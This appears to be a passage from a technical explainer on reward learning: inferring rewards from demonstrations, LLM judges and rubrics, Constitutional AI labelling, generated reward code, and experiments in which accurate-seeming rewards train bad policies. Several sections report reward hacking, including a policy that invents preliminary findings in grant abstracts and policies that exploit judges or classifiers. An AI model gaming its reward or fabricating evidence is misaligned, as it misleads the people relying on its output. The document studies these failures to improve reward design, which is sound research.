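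For example, let Φ increase by 1 per cell, from −4 in cell 1 to 0 at the exit in cell 5. The shaping then adds a point for each step right and subtracts one for each step left. Any route from cell 3 to the exit gains exactly 2 points, even with detours, so demonstrations give no evidence about whether the true reward contains these points.

The extra points can still favor the wrong behavior if the environment changes. Suppose the fitted reward is 1 point for the exit plus the shaping, and the exit moves to cell 1. Walking left to the exit now earns 1 − 2 = −1, while walking right to the far wall and staying there earns 2. The shaping was harmless before only because every attempt ended where Φ was zero, and Φ is −4 at the new exit. A developer who plans to reuse an inferred reward in a changed environment therefore has to test it there.

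Demonstrations alone cannot establish what a person wants if that person may act irrationally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe behaviour as the result of two unknowns, what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions. The same behaviour fits a perfectly rational person who values doing exactly what they did, a perfectly perverse person who wants the opposite, and a person with fixed habits who wants nothing. These explanations predict the same action in every situation, so more demonstrations could not distinguish them.

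Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation fails, because the three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic explanation would have to describe human biases in detail, so it is probably more complicated.

The theorem applies when researchers have only observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. In practice, they add an assumption about how people make mistakes. Maximum-entropy methods assume that mistakes are random and that worse ones are rarer. If a carer pauses halfway through each spoonful because of a stiff shoulder, these methods infer that the carer wants to pause. Rankings or answers to direct questions can correct this mistake, but they add information that the demonstrations don't contain. Li and colleagues make a related practical point about safety, where a developer needs to know exactly where the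 permitted actions end. Good demonstrations stay well inside that boundary, so they give little information about where it is.

### Demonstrations for chatbots

Zeng and colleagues alternate between training a policy on the current reward model and refitting the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. In each comparison, the demonstration counts as the preferred response and the policy's response as the rejected one.

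The first test used summaries of Reddit posts. A 6.9-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on human preferences wrote 10,000 summaries as demonstrations. A 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on those summaries beat the demonstrator's summaries in 24% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Training on the inferred reward raised this to 33%. Nobody labelled comparisons for the experiment, but the demonstrator's training on human preferences influenced the summaries it wrote.

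The second test used UltraChat, a public dataset of dialogues, and an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Two rounds of reward learning raised the model's score from 5.37 to 6.60 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, and its average on six academic benchmarks from 60.0% to 62.8%. SPIN, a competing method that also pairs demonstrations with the model's own responses but has no separate reward model, reached 6.16 on MT-Bench after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

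Zeng and colleagues also tested the reward model on RewardBench, a collection of human-checked comparisons. Its average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, with large gains on ordinary chat and reasoning. On safety, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing, probably because dialogues full of helpful answers contain few examples of when to refuse. Anyone who fits a reward to demonstrations should check it separately on behaviour the demonstrations leave out.

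Sun and van der Schaar tried to stop the reward model from learning to identify who wrote a response. They fine-tuned a model on demonstrations written by GPT-4, then trained the classifier to separate the fine-tuned model's responses from those the same model gave before fine-tuning. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so more of the difference between them should reflect what the model learned in fine-tuning. This amounts to a two-level ranking, with the fine-tuned model's responses above the earlier ones. The method uses only supervised learning and assumes that fine-tuning made the model better.

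The data were prompts from Anthropic's public collection, with about 43,000 demonstrations for helpfulness and 26,000 for harmlessness. According to a separate reward model, plain fine-tuning exceeded the demonstrator's score on harmlessness but fell short of it on helpfulness, perhaps because there are many more ways to be helpful than to decline. Sun and van der Schaar then sampled several responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and kept the one their reward scored highest. GPT-4 chose the selected responses over single responses from the same model in 93% of helpfulness comparisons and 68% of harmlessness comparisons.

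Part of that gain comes from having several responses to choose from. The comparison with a reward model fitted to human preferences is fairer, because both methods chose from several samples. The demonstration-based reward won 42% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost 23%, while on helpfulness it won 32% and lost 38%. The rest were ties. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which may favour a reward that learned GPT-4's style.

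### Combining demonstrations with preferences

Chatbot developers often have both kinds of data and use them in sequence, with demonstrations for fine-tuning and preferences for the reward model. Li and colleagues fit one reward to both by maximising

w × (log-probability of the demonstrations under the policy that is best for the reward) + (log-probability of the preference labels)

The weight w balances the two datasets. The preference term can be trained by supervised learning. The demonstration term has the gradient described above, so it requires a policy during training.

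They argue that joint fitting works better when the two datasets differ greatly in size. In a simplified setting, they show that the usual sequence produces a policy that follows the sum of two separately estimated rewards, so a reward based on a few hundred comparisons can distort one based on many thousands of demonstrations. Joint fitting instead averages what the two datasets imply about behaviour, giving more weight to the larger one.

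The demonstrations in the experiments were 10,000 preferred responses from the Anthropic collection, and the models had 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Joint fitting scored higher than the usual sequence at every model size and at every ratio of demonstrations to comparisons tested. It also scored highest in a comparison of 7-billion-parameter models trained on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 preference pairs. On simulated robots, joint fitting improved on the policy from cloning, which was already good, but the usual preference stage did not. The chatbot scores on the Anthropic data come from another reward model, not from people.

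### Inferring rewards for reasoning

Since late 2025, several teams have inferred rewards from expert solutions and used them to train language models that reason before they answer. Where a program can check the answers, the teams can compare the inferred reward with the program's results.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives a critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and the critic must pick out the expert's or declare a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) shows a judge one answer at a time and uses the judge's estimate of whether it is a reference answer as the reward. Both methods keep training the critic or judge alongside the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) scores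 the reasoning itself. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Task | Source | Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | Inferred reward | Reward from an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine four numbers to make 24 | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
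| Reach a target number, in Python | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical formula from a text description of a molecule | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Fanconi and colleagues | 70.1 | 85.8 | – |
| Mixed academic questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Fanconi and colleagues | 47.2 | 43.3 | – |

Fine-tuning did so badly at multiplication because the demonstrations contained only final answers. It taught the model to state the product immediately, while training with the inferred reward let the model work it out first. On the chemistry task, where intermediate steps mattered less, fine-tuning did better than every reward. It also requires the fewest resources, so it makes sense to try it first.

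Fine-tuning on demonstrations can reduce accuracy even when they include the reasoning. Wu and colleagues collected four solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each of 7,000 mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 28.4% on five mathematics benchmarks before training and 20.6% after fine-tuning on these solutions. Training with an answer checker alone instead raised the average to 31.7%, and training with both the checker and an inferred reward raised it to 33.5%. The inferred reward did not come from demonstrations alone, because the checker also kept the policy's correct attempts from being counted as bad examples.

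Fanconi and colleagues count a policy's reasoning as good if its final answer matches the expert's. For an arithmetic problem with one correct answer, this is much the same as checking the answer, though they describe the method as working without a verifier. It beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. It was much less stable when the reward scored every token instead of only the end of the response. One such run scored 38.4% on school mathematics, and in others the learned reward rose while accuracy did not.

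The loop needs careful balancing. On general mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie option lowered the accuracy of Cai and colleagues' method from 41.3% to 38.6%. Without a store of old answers to keep the critic trained on earlier tricks, accuracy fell to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning. Bou and colleagues pause the judge's training when it becomes too accurate, because the policy can't learn from a judge that always recognises it. A larger judge also improved accuracy on the Python task, from 71.8% with 1.7 billion parameters to 87.8% with 32 billion.

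Bou and colleagues also compared their judge with a prompted one by training policies to write research paper abstracts. The reference abstracts were all biomedical. The prompted judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 with fixed weights. Its prompt specified the field and included a real abstract alongside each generated one. The reward rose steadily under this judge, but 125 of the policy's last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Under the judge that kept learning, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical. The two judges were also different models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning from demonstrations.

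Their last task was to write the abstract of a grant application from its title alone. Biomedical researchers shown a real and a generated abstract mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time when the trained policy wrote it, compared with 21% to 37% for leading commercial models. The policy had learned to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings, as real applicants do, but it had none, so it made them up. The reward did not penalize this because it measured only resemblance to real abstracts.

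## Having a language model supply the reward

A developer who wants to penalise invented findings in a grant abstract can say so in one sentence, and a large language model can turn that sentence into a reward. The language model can judge the policy's behaviour during training, label comparisons to train an ordinary reward model, or write the reward function as code.

These arrangements differ greatly in how often the language model has to run. Training the feeding robot took 50,000 attempts of 200 steps each, so a model that scored every step would run 10 million times, and one that scored whole attempts would run 50,000 times. A model that labels comparisons runs once per comparison, which for simulated robots means a few hundred to a few thousand times. A model that writes reward code might run once, or a few dozen times if the developer wants alternatives and revisions.

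### Judging behaviour during training

Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3 as a judge in their negotiation study. For a chatbot, a training step with an LLM judge usually goes like this:

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, often eight or more.
2. The judge receives the prompt, a response and instructions on what to reward.
3. A program reads the judge's output and turns it into a number.
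4. The training algorithm makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

A common algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so only differences in reward between these responses matter.

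The simplest instruction is to give a single score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a judge rate the whole response from 0 to 10, and the reward is that rating divided by ten. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a computer will respond to an agent's actions, instead has the judge score five qualities from 1 to 5 and multiplies the average by five, so scores of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 give a reward of 20. If the judge returns no valid score, the reward is zero.

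A judge can instead pick the better of two responses. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *RankBuffer* (2026) notes that judges are still sensitive to a response's position and length, so the second order is a useful precaution. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each response with one fixed reference, which takes only eight calls for eight responses. It also reduces the judge's confidence in long responses, to stop the policy from winning by writing more.

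### Rubrics and their arithmetic

The third kind of instruction is a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational assessment, where a marker follows written criteria instead of an overall impression. In the version most suited to automatic judging, each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the response. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Good properties have positive weights and bad properties have negative ones, and the reward is

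R = (weights of the good properties present + sizes of the weights of the bad properties absent) / (sizes of all the weights)

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 5 for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −2 for stating a diagnosis as certain. A response that tells the user to call an ambulance, doesn't ask about duration and states no diagnosis earns (5 + 0 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. If it also states a diagnosis as certain, it earns (5 + 0 + 0)/10 = 0.5.

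An empty response earns 0.2 under this formula because it contains no diagnosis. *MetaRubric* (2026) removes this credit by subtracting what a response gets for merely avoiding bad properties, then rescaling so that a perfect response still earns 1. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels all credit for good properties if a response has a bad one. The table applies each rule to the chest-pain rubric, without the papers' other adjustments.

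| Response | Usual formula | Baseline subtracted | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance only | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Ambulance and a certain diagnosis | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Ambulance, duration and a certain diagnosis | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Empty | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rules usually train the policy in the same way. Multiplying the first column by 1.25 and subtracting 0.25 gives the second, and GRPO cancels any such change. The difference matters only if the developer adds another reward or cuts off scores below zero. The veto changes what the policy learns, because under either of the other rules a response can state a false diagnosis and still score higher than the cautious response in the first row, as long as it also asks about duration. A developer who considers a property unacceptable should therefore use a veto or a much larger weight.

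### Who writes the rubric, and what judging costs

Experts can write the rubrics, as they did for *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for drafting and transactional work. More often a language model writes them, usually in one or a few calls, according to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026). Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a rubric for each of their prompts before training began. Each rubric was written only once, and every response to that prompt was graded on the same criteria.

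Generated rubrics need checking because they can reward unsupported claims. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested them on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. In one case, the evidence contained no trials on preventing an infection and no figure for the probability, yet an unsupported inference scored higher under the rubric than a response that kept to the evidence.

If the judge considers one criterion at a time, each response requires one call per criterion. In a small run, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, or 12,800 responses. The rubrics had 7.44 criteria on average, so the run needed about 95,000 verdicts. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent per response.

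Getting verdicts from a language model becomes harder as training runs grow. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, describes computing rewards with language models as a primary bottleneck. Better judges also cost more. On medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three leading models on 82.9% of criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% but was much more expensive to run. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries a cheaper design, in which a simple classifier attached to a judge model with fixed weights gives the verdict, instead of the model writing yes or no.

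A model that judges robot trials must be able to interpret images. In the experiments in *Position* (2026), GPT-5 reviews a whole trial in one query, reasons about what happened and then returns a reward for every step. For the feeding robot, this would reduce the number of calls from 10 million to 50,000.

Some criteria need no judge at all. Weng and colleagues had a language model turn requirements such as word limits and forbidden phrases into small programs. Their reward combines the rubric score, the overall rating and the share of these programs that the response passes:

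R = (rubric + programs + α × rating) / (2 + α)

Suppose a prompt asks for a 150-word apology and α = 1. A response with a rubric score of 0.7 and a rating of 0.8 earns (0.7 + 1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83 if it meets the word limit, and 0.5 if it doesn't. This combination raised one judge's accuracy on RM-Bench from 87.5% to 91.1%. On another benchmark, the same judge gained 9.2 points on precise instructions but only 1.7 on safety, as one would expect if the programs accounted for much of the improvement.

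### What a user can correct in a judge

The user can read the judge's instructions, the rubric and every verdict, which often comes with an explanation. If the policy learns to add pointless disclaimers, the user can find the criterion that rewarded them and rewrite it. The judge can then score the next batch of responses using the new wording, without the user having to collect labels or refit a reward model.

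The judge model's interpretation of words like "clear" or "sympathetic" comes from pretraining and any later training by its developer, and the user can't inspect it. The facts the judge relies on come from the same training, so a judge with outdated information about a drug will mark down responses that correct it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits the judge's discretion by using programs instead wherever possible and showing the judge only the context it needs for each criterion.

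*Thomson* points out that a judge may score the same response differently from one run to the next. If all eight responses in a group are equally good, their scores differ only because of this noise, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as real differences in quality. Weng and colleagues left out the division. Scoring each response several times and averaging would reduce the noise, but would require proportionally more judge calls.

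### Labelling comparisons for a reward model

A language model can do its judging before policy training begins. It labels pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method at Anthropic to train an assistant to avoid harmful responses without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. Their procedure had five steps:

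1. A helpful but often harmful assistant answered prompts that invited harm. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, following a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 such prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a language model had written the rest.
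3. A second language model, the labeller, received the conversation, both responses and one of the principles as a multiple-choice question. One principle began "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"
4. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels and to 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model on the scores from the reward model.

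In the third step, the labeller doesn't have to write an answer, because the researchers read the probabilities it gives to "(A)" and "(B)" and rescale them to add up to one. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. A plain label of "A is better" would keep pushing the two scores apart. The probabilities worked much better than plain labels, and Bai and colleagues think this is because they matched fairly accurately how often the labeller was right.

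The labeller was more accurate when it reasoned in writing first, but it then almost always gave one answer a probability near 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6 corrected this. The fitted gap between the two answers' rewards could then be no more than about 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a label of 0.99.

Labelling took one call per comparison, and each reward after that took a single pass through the reward model. Reinforcement learning used about 1.3 million prompts, so a judge that scored just one response to each would have needed seven times as many calls as the labeller did. A developer can also reuse the same reward model to train several policies. In this project, the rewriting in the first step probably took more computation than the labelling, because it produced four criticisms and four new answers for every prompt.

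The result is a learned reward model, so under distribution shift it can misjudge even responses the labeller would have judged correctly. Bai and colleagues tried to limit this early in training by using the same model to write the labelled responses and as the starting point for policy training. The reward model also learns the labeller's mistakes. Its held-out accuracy measures how well it predicts the labeller's judgements, so high accuracy doesn't show that people would agree with them.

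*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" can mean either that a language model labels data for a reward model or that it supplies the reward directly. Anyone judging such a system therefore needs to know which model produced the scores that the policy trained on.

A user can read the principles and the labels, but can't read the weights of the fitted reward model. Corrections take longer than with a judge, because the language model has to relabel the pairs and the developer has to refit the reward model, but they are still much faster than with human labels. When trained for too long, Anthropic's assistant became preachy and told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or excessive reactions, and the responses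 seemed to improve. By contrast, their older human labels had probably rewarded evasive answers, and changing those labels would have meant hiring people to label the pairs again.

How the labeller applies the principles depends heavily on its pretraining. Under one principle, it chooses the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give, and it learned what such a person is like from its pretraining text. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and say that a wider group of people should redevelop them.

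### Writing the reward as code

In the third arrangement, a language model writes a program that computes the reward, and it plays no part in scoring. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *TEXT2REWARD*, gave GPT-4 an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", a description of the simulator's objects and variables, and some useful mathematical functions. In some runs, GPT-4 also saw the reward code for a similar task. The procedure then ran as follows:

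1. GPT-4 writes a reward function.
2. An interpreter runs it. If it crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the reward.
4. A person watches a video of the policy and says what is wrong.
5. GPT-4 revises the code, and a new policy trains on it.

Each round takes one call, plus any retries. The third step uses most of the computing time. It took from half an hour to ten hours per task on machines with one graphics processor each.

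On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, policies trained on the generated code did about as well as policies trained on expert-written rewards, or better, in both success rate and learning speed. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards, which makes this result more convincing. They also taught two simulated robots six movements that had no expert reward, including flips and waving a leg. Success rates were between 94% and 100%, though the researchers judged success by watching videos.

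The comments in the fourth step can clarify an ambiguous instruction. When GPT-4 was told to make a four-legged robot lie down, it wrote a reward that put the robot on its back. After one sentence of feedback, it revised the reward so that the robot lay on its belly. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from an example. The gain was smaller when it had started without one. The researchers gave the feedback themselves.

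*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model less freedom. In a first call, GPT-4 fills in a template that describes the motion. For a robot dog standing on two legs, the description sets the body's upward angle to 90 degrees and its height to 0.7 metres. In a second call, GPT-4 turns the description into settings for reward terms that the researchers wrote in advance. Each term is a penalty that grows with the distance from its target. A planner uses the reward to search for good movements while the robot is moving, without training a policy, so the user sees the effect of an instruction immediately.

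The researchers tested nine tasks for the robot dog and eight for a robot arm with a hand. The method solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for a language model that could only combine ready-made skills. The 90% figure comes from letting the system write several rewards and keep the best, so someone who tries only one should expect a lower success rate. A real arm lifted an apple and a cube in seven of ten attempts each, and opened a drawer in eight of ten.

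Without the first call, the code for opening a drawer often rewarded the open drawer but not moving the hand toward the handle. The method needs a new template for each type of robot, and its reward terms can't change during a task. Some goals, such as walking gracefully, are hard to put into words.

Code is the easiest of these rewards to inspect, because a programmer can read every term, change any weight by hand, and notice when part of the task is missing. On one door-opening task, the generated reward trained a policy faster than the experts' reward did, partly because it made the task easier by leaving out the final stage, holding the door steady. Code is also limited to the variables that the simulator provides, so it can miss spilled food just as a fitted reward can.

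The model relies on pretraining to break the task into steps, such as approaching an object before grasping it, and to estimate the reward weights. An example in the prompt can override this prior knowledge. When given an example, GPT-4 usually separated the stages of a task more clearly, but on the door task its code left out the reward for moving the door.

A developer can also test reward code without training a policy each time. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, use the new code to score recorded successes and failures. If the successes don't score higher, the language model revises the code. They compare average rewards per step because an attempt usually ends when it succeeds, so a long failure can collect more in total. Suppose a robot that successfully feeds someone gets 0.8 for each of 50 steps, while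 one that hovers near the person's mouth gets 0.3 for each of 200 steps. The success has the higher average but the lower total, 40 compared with 60. This reward would pass the test, but a policy that maximises the total would still learn to hover. Passing the test therefore justifies training a policy but doesn't prove that the reward is right.

Trying more candidates takes more computation. Sun and colleagues count one query per round for their own method, with two rounds of revision. They count 16 queries in each of five rounds, or 80 in total, for Eureka, another system that writes reward code. Eureka also trains policies in every round and needs the true reward to choose among them.

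### What developers reported using in 2026

Published reports on new models describe, often briefly, how developers reward tasks without checkable answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that production systems increasingly use criteria resembling rubrics, but that developers only partly document this practice.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes the clearest break with fitted reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced models that return only a number with rubric-based prompts and a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says that this needs only a small set of human annotations and makes the scoring very robust. The risk is that a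 gap in the model's knowledge will affect both its answer and its score for that answer.

*GLM-5* (2026) uses several kinds of reward because each has a different weakness. Rules are exact but cover few cases. Reward models that score the finished response directly are consistent and efficient to train with, but easier for a policy to exploit. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. The report presents these as general lessons, without measurements.

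| Report | Tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | writing, role-play, translation, general questions | rules, direct reward models and generative reward models |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | general chat | generative reward model that compares each response with a reference |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | research reports | judge that marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | tasks that are hard to verify | the policy as generative reward model, with rubrics |
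| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | predicting a computer's response | judge's scores and program checks, mixed nine to one |
| *AgentOmnia* | long tasks for agents | rules, rubrics or both, converted to 0 or 1 |
| *Thomson* | drafting and transactional work | judges with expert rubrics, plus a judge that applies a constitution |

Most of these reports come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights, and practice elsewhere may differ. Developers in this group now usually have a language model judge responses during training, and they add program checks where they can. *Qwen-AgentWorld* explains that its checks are meant to prevent the policy from exploiting the judge.

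Few of the judges rely on a prompt alone. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses selected preference pairs to train the judge that compares chat responses, with a loss like that of an ordinary reward model. *Thomson* calibrates its judges against experts' preferences. *GLM-5* also trains on responses written by human experts, because a model that learns only from model-written text drifts towards a wordy, formulaic style.

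## Why a reward with high test accuracy can train bad behaviour

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons that it orders correctly, whether people or a language model supplied the labels. The test comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so they don't test the model on the unfamiliar behaviour that policy training produces. Mistakes about such behaviour don't lower the test accuracy, but they can determine what the policy learns to do.

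### Three robots with accurate rewards

Tien and colleagues measured the effect on the feeding task and two other simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target, and in itch scratching, a robot arm has to scratch a particular spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and recorded its attempts while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 attempts, and they labelled all 52,326 possible pairs with the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. The held-out test used 1,770 pairs from another 60 attempts made the same way. The success rates below are averages over three training runs.

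| Task | Comparisons | Held-out accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Using 67 times as many comparisons helped the feeding robot a great deal and the other two hardly at all.

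Poor policy training can't explain these results. Under the fitted feeding reward, the policy trained on it had an average return of 277, while the policy trained on the true reward had only 124. Under the true reward, the same two policies earned −27 and 129. Training found a policy that scored very high on the fitted reward, but that reward ranked the two policies in the wrong order.

The feeding reward's main error was that it kept increasing as the spoon moved past the mouth. The true reward contains a term like −|x|, where x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values for positions behind it. This term is highest at the mouth. The fitted reward relied on something close to −x, which equals −|x| when the spoon is in front of the face, as it is in most recorded attempts. At 20, 10 and 0 centimetres, both terms give −20, −10 and 0. At 15 centimetres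 behind the mouth, the true term gives −15 and the fitted term gives +15, which is more than it gives for reaching the mouth. The trained robot could therefore carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, though it still fed the person in 60% of attempts.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly scored recorded attempts with a folded arm below successful ones, but the arm wasn't spinning fast in those attempts. Turning speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data, so the model gave turning speed a small positive weight. If the weight were 0.01 per unit of speed, it would add at most 0.05 at recorded speeds of up to 5 units, too little to change the order of many pairs, but it would add 5 points on every step at 500 units.

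Tien and colleagues call this failure *reward misidentification*. The fitted reward has high test accuracy, but the policy trained on it does badly under the true reward. They use the term *causal confusion* when the model has relied on something that merely accompanies good behaviour.

### What made the rewards worse

Reacher's true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the size of the action, not on joint angles or turning speeds. Tien and colleagues call irrelevant inputs like these *distractors*. Removing all of them from the reward model's input greatly improved the Reacher policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left more of them in. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its reward model misused the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward does depend on.

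Two departures from perfect labelling made the policies far worse without lowering the reward models' held-out accuracy. In one test, the researchers drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always choosing the better attempt, which mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs. In the other, the simulated labeller skipped every pair in which both attempts were poor. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on unseen pairs produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

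To find out where the errors were, the researchers measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward using EPIC, which ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. The feeding reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the attempts used for fitting (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the behaviour that policies reached in training (0.164 against 0.130). Random mistakes cancel out when many comparisons cover the same behaviour, but not when there are hardly any, which may be why so little noise did so much harm. In a separate comparison, a larger network also matched the true reward better on the fitting data and worse on the behaviour reached in training.

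Hiding a cause of the preferences from the model does more obvious damage. When the feeding reward had no information about the food, its EPIC distance from the true reward on the fitting data was 0.684, compared with 0.165 for the reward that had it. Measuring this difference doesn't require training a policy, but it does require knowing the true reward.

Reward learning failed on the itch-scratching task even when the model had every relevant input, no distractors and perfect labels. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and isn't pressing too hard. The model never learned this combination of conditions. It gave too much weight to two of the arm's joints, and the policy turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch. Adding one input that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred sharply improved performance.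 A developer who knows which event matters can often supply it as an input.

Tien and colleagues also tried two fixes. The first penalised the policy for behaving unlike the reward model's training data, as estimated by a classifier trained beforehand. The policy exploited the classifier's mistakes as well, and did even worse. The second fix was to keep labelling, adding comparisons that involved ten new attempts by the latest policy after each short round of policy training. After 50 rounds, held-out accuracy was very high but the true return was still poor. This is weak evidence against continued labelling, because they describe the test as preliminary and Christiano and colleagues trained good policies by labelling throughout.

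### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

When labelling continues during training, new labels keep correcting the reward model on whatever the current policy does, so a good final policy doesn't show that the final reward model is good. To test the reward model separately, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train new policies from random starting weights.

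Their main test was HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, which a program labelled in 50 rounds. They varied only how much the first policy trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps. They fitted ten reward models at each setting and trained five new policies on each model. When the first policy trained more, it ran better, but the new policies ran worse.

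McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the mix of clips. With 1 million steps of training, the first policy improved slowly, so the labelled clips ranged from bad to good. With 8 million, it was soon running well, so most comparisons were between two good clips. The reward model trained on these could rank good running but had learned little about how to get from stumbling to running, which a policy with random weights needs first. A feeding reward fitted mostly to pairs of neat meals would have the same weakness, since an untrained robot starts by moving the spoon at random. Similar information was lost in Tien and colleagues' experiment when the labeller skipped pairs of poor attempts.

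This explanation is a hypothesis, and the effect may depend on the task. In a simple 10-by-10 grid, training the first policy for longer did not harm the new policies, although the learned reward drifted away from the true reward.

A *reward ensemble* can make new policies more reliable. It averages several reward models, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons. In a second grid world, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inner room from an outer one, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy usually stayed there, so the comparisons covered little of the outer room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five, every new policy did at least as well as the first. The ensemble made almost no difference to the first policy.

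Where data are missing, each network's output is largely arbitrary, and one cell with a mistakenly high score is enough to make a policy go wrong. Suppose the inner room is worth 10 points, and one network gives 15 to an empty corner of the outer room while the other four give it 0. A policy trained on the first network alone goes to the corner. The average score for the corner is only 3, so a policy trained on the ensemble stays in the inner room. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. If all five had learned the signed distance to the mouth, their average would still favour putting the spoon behind the head.

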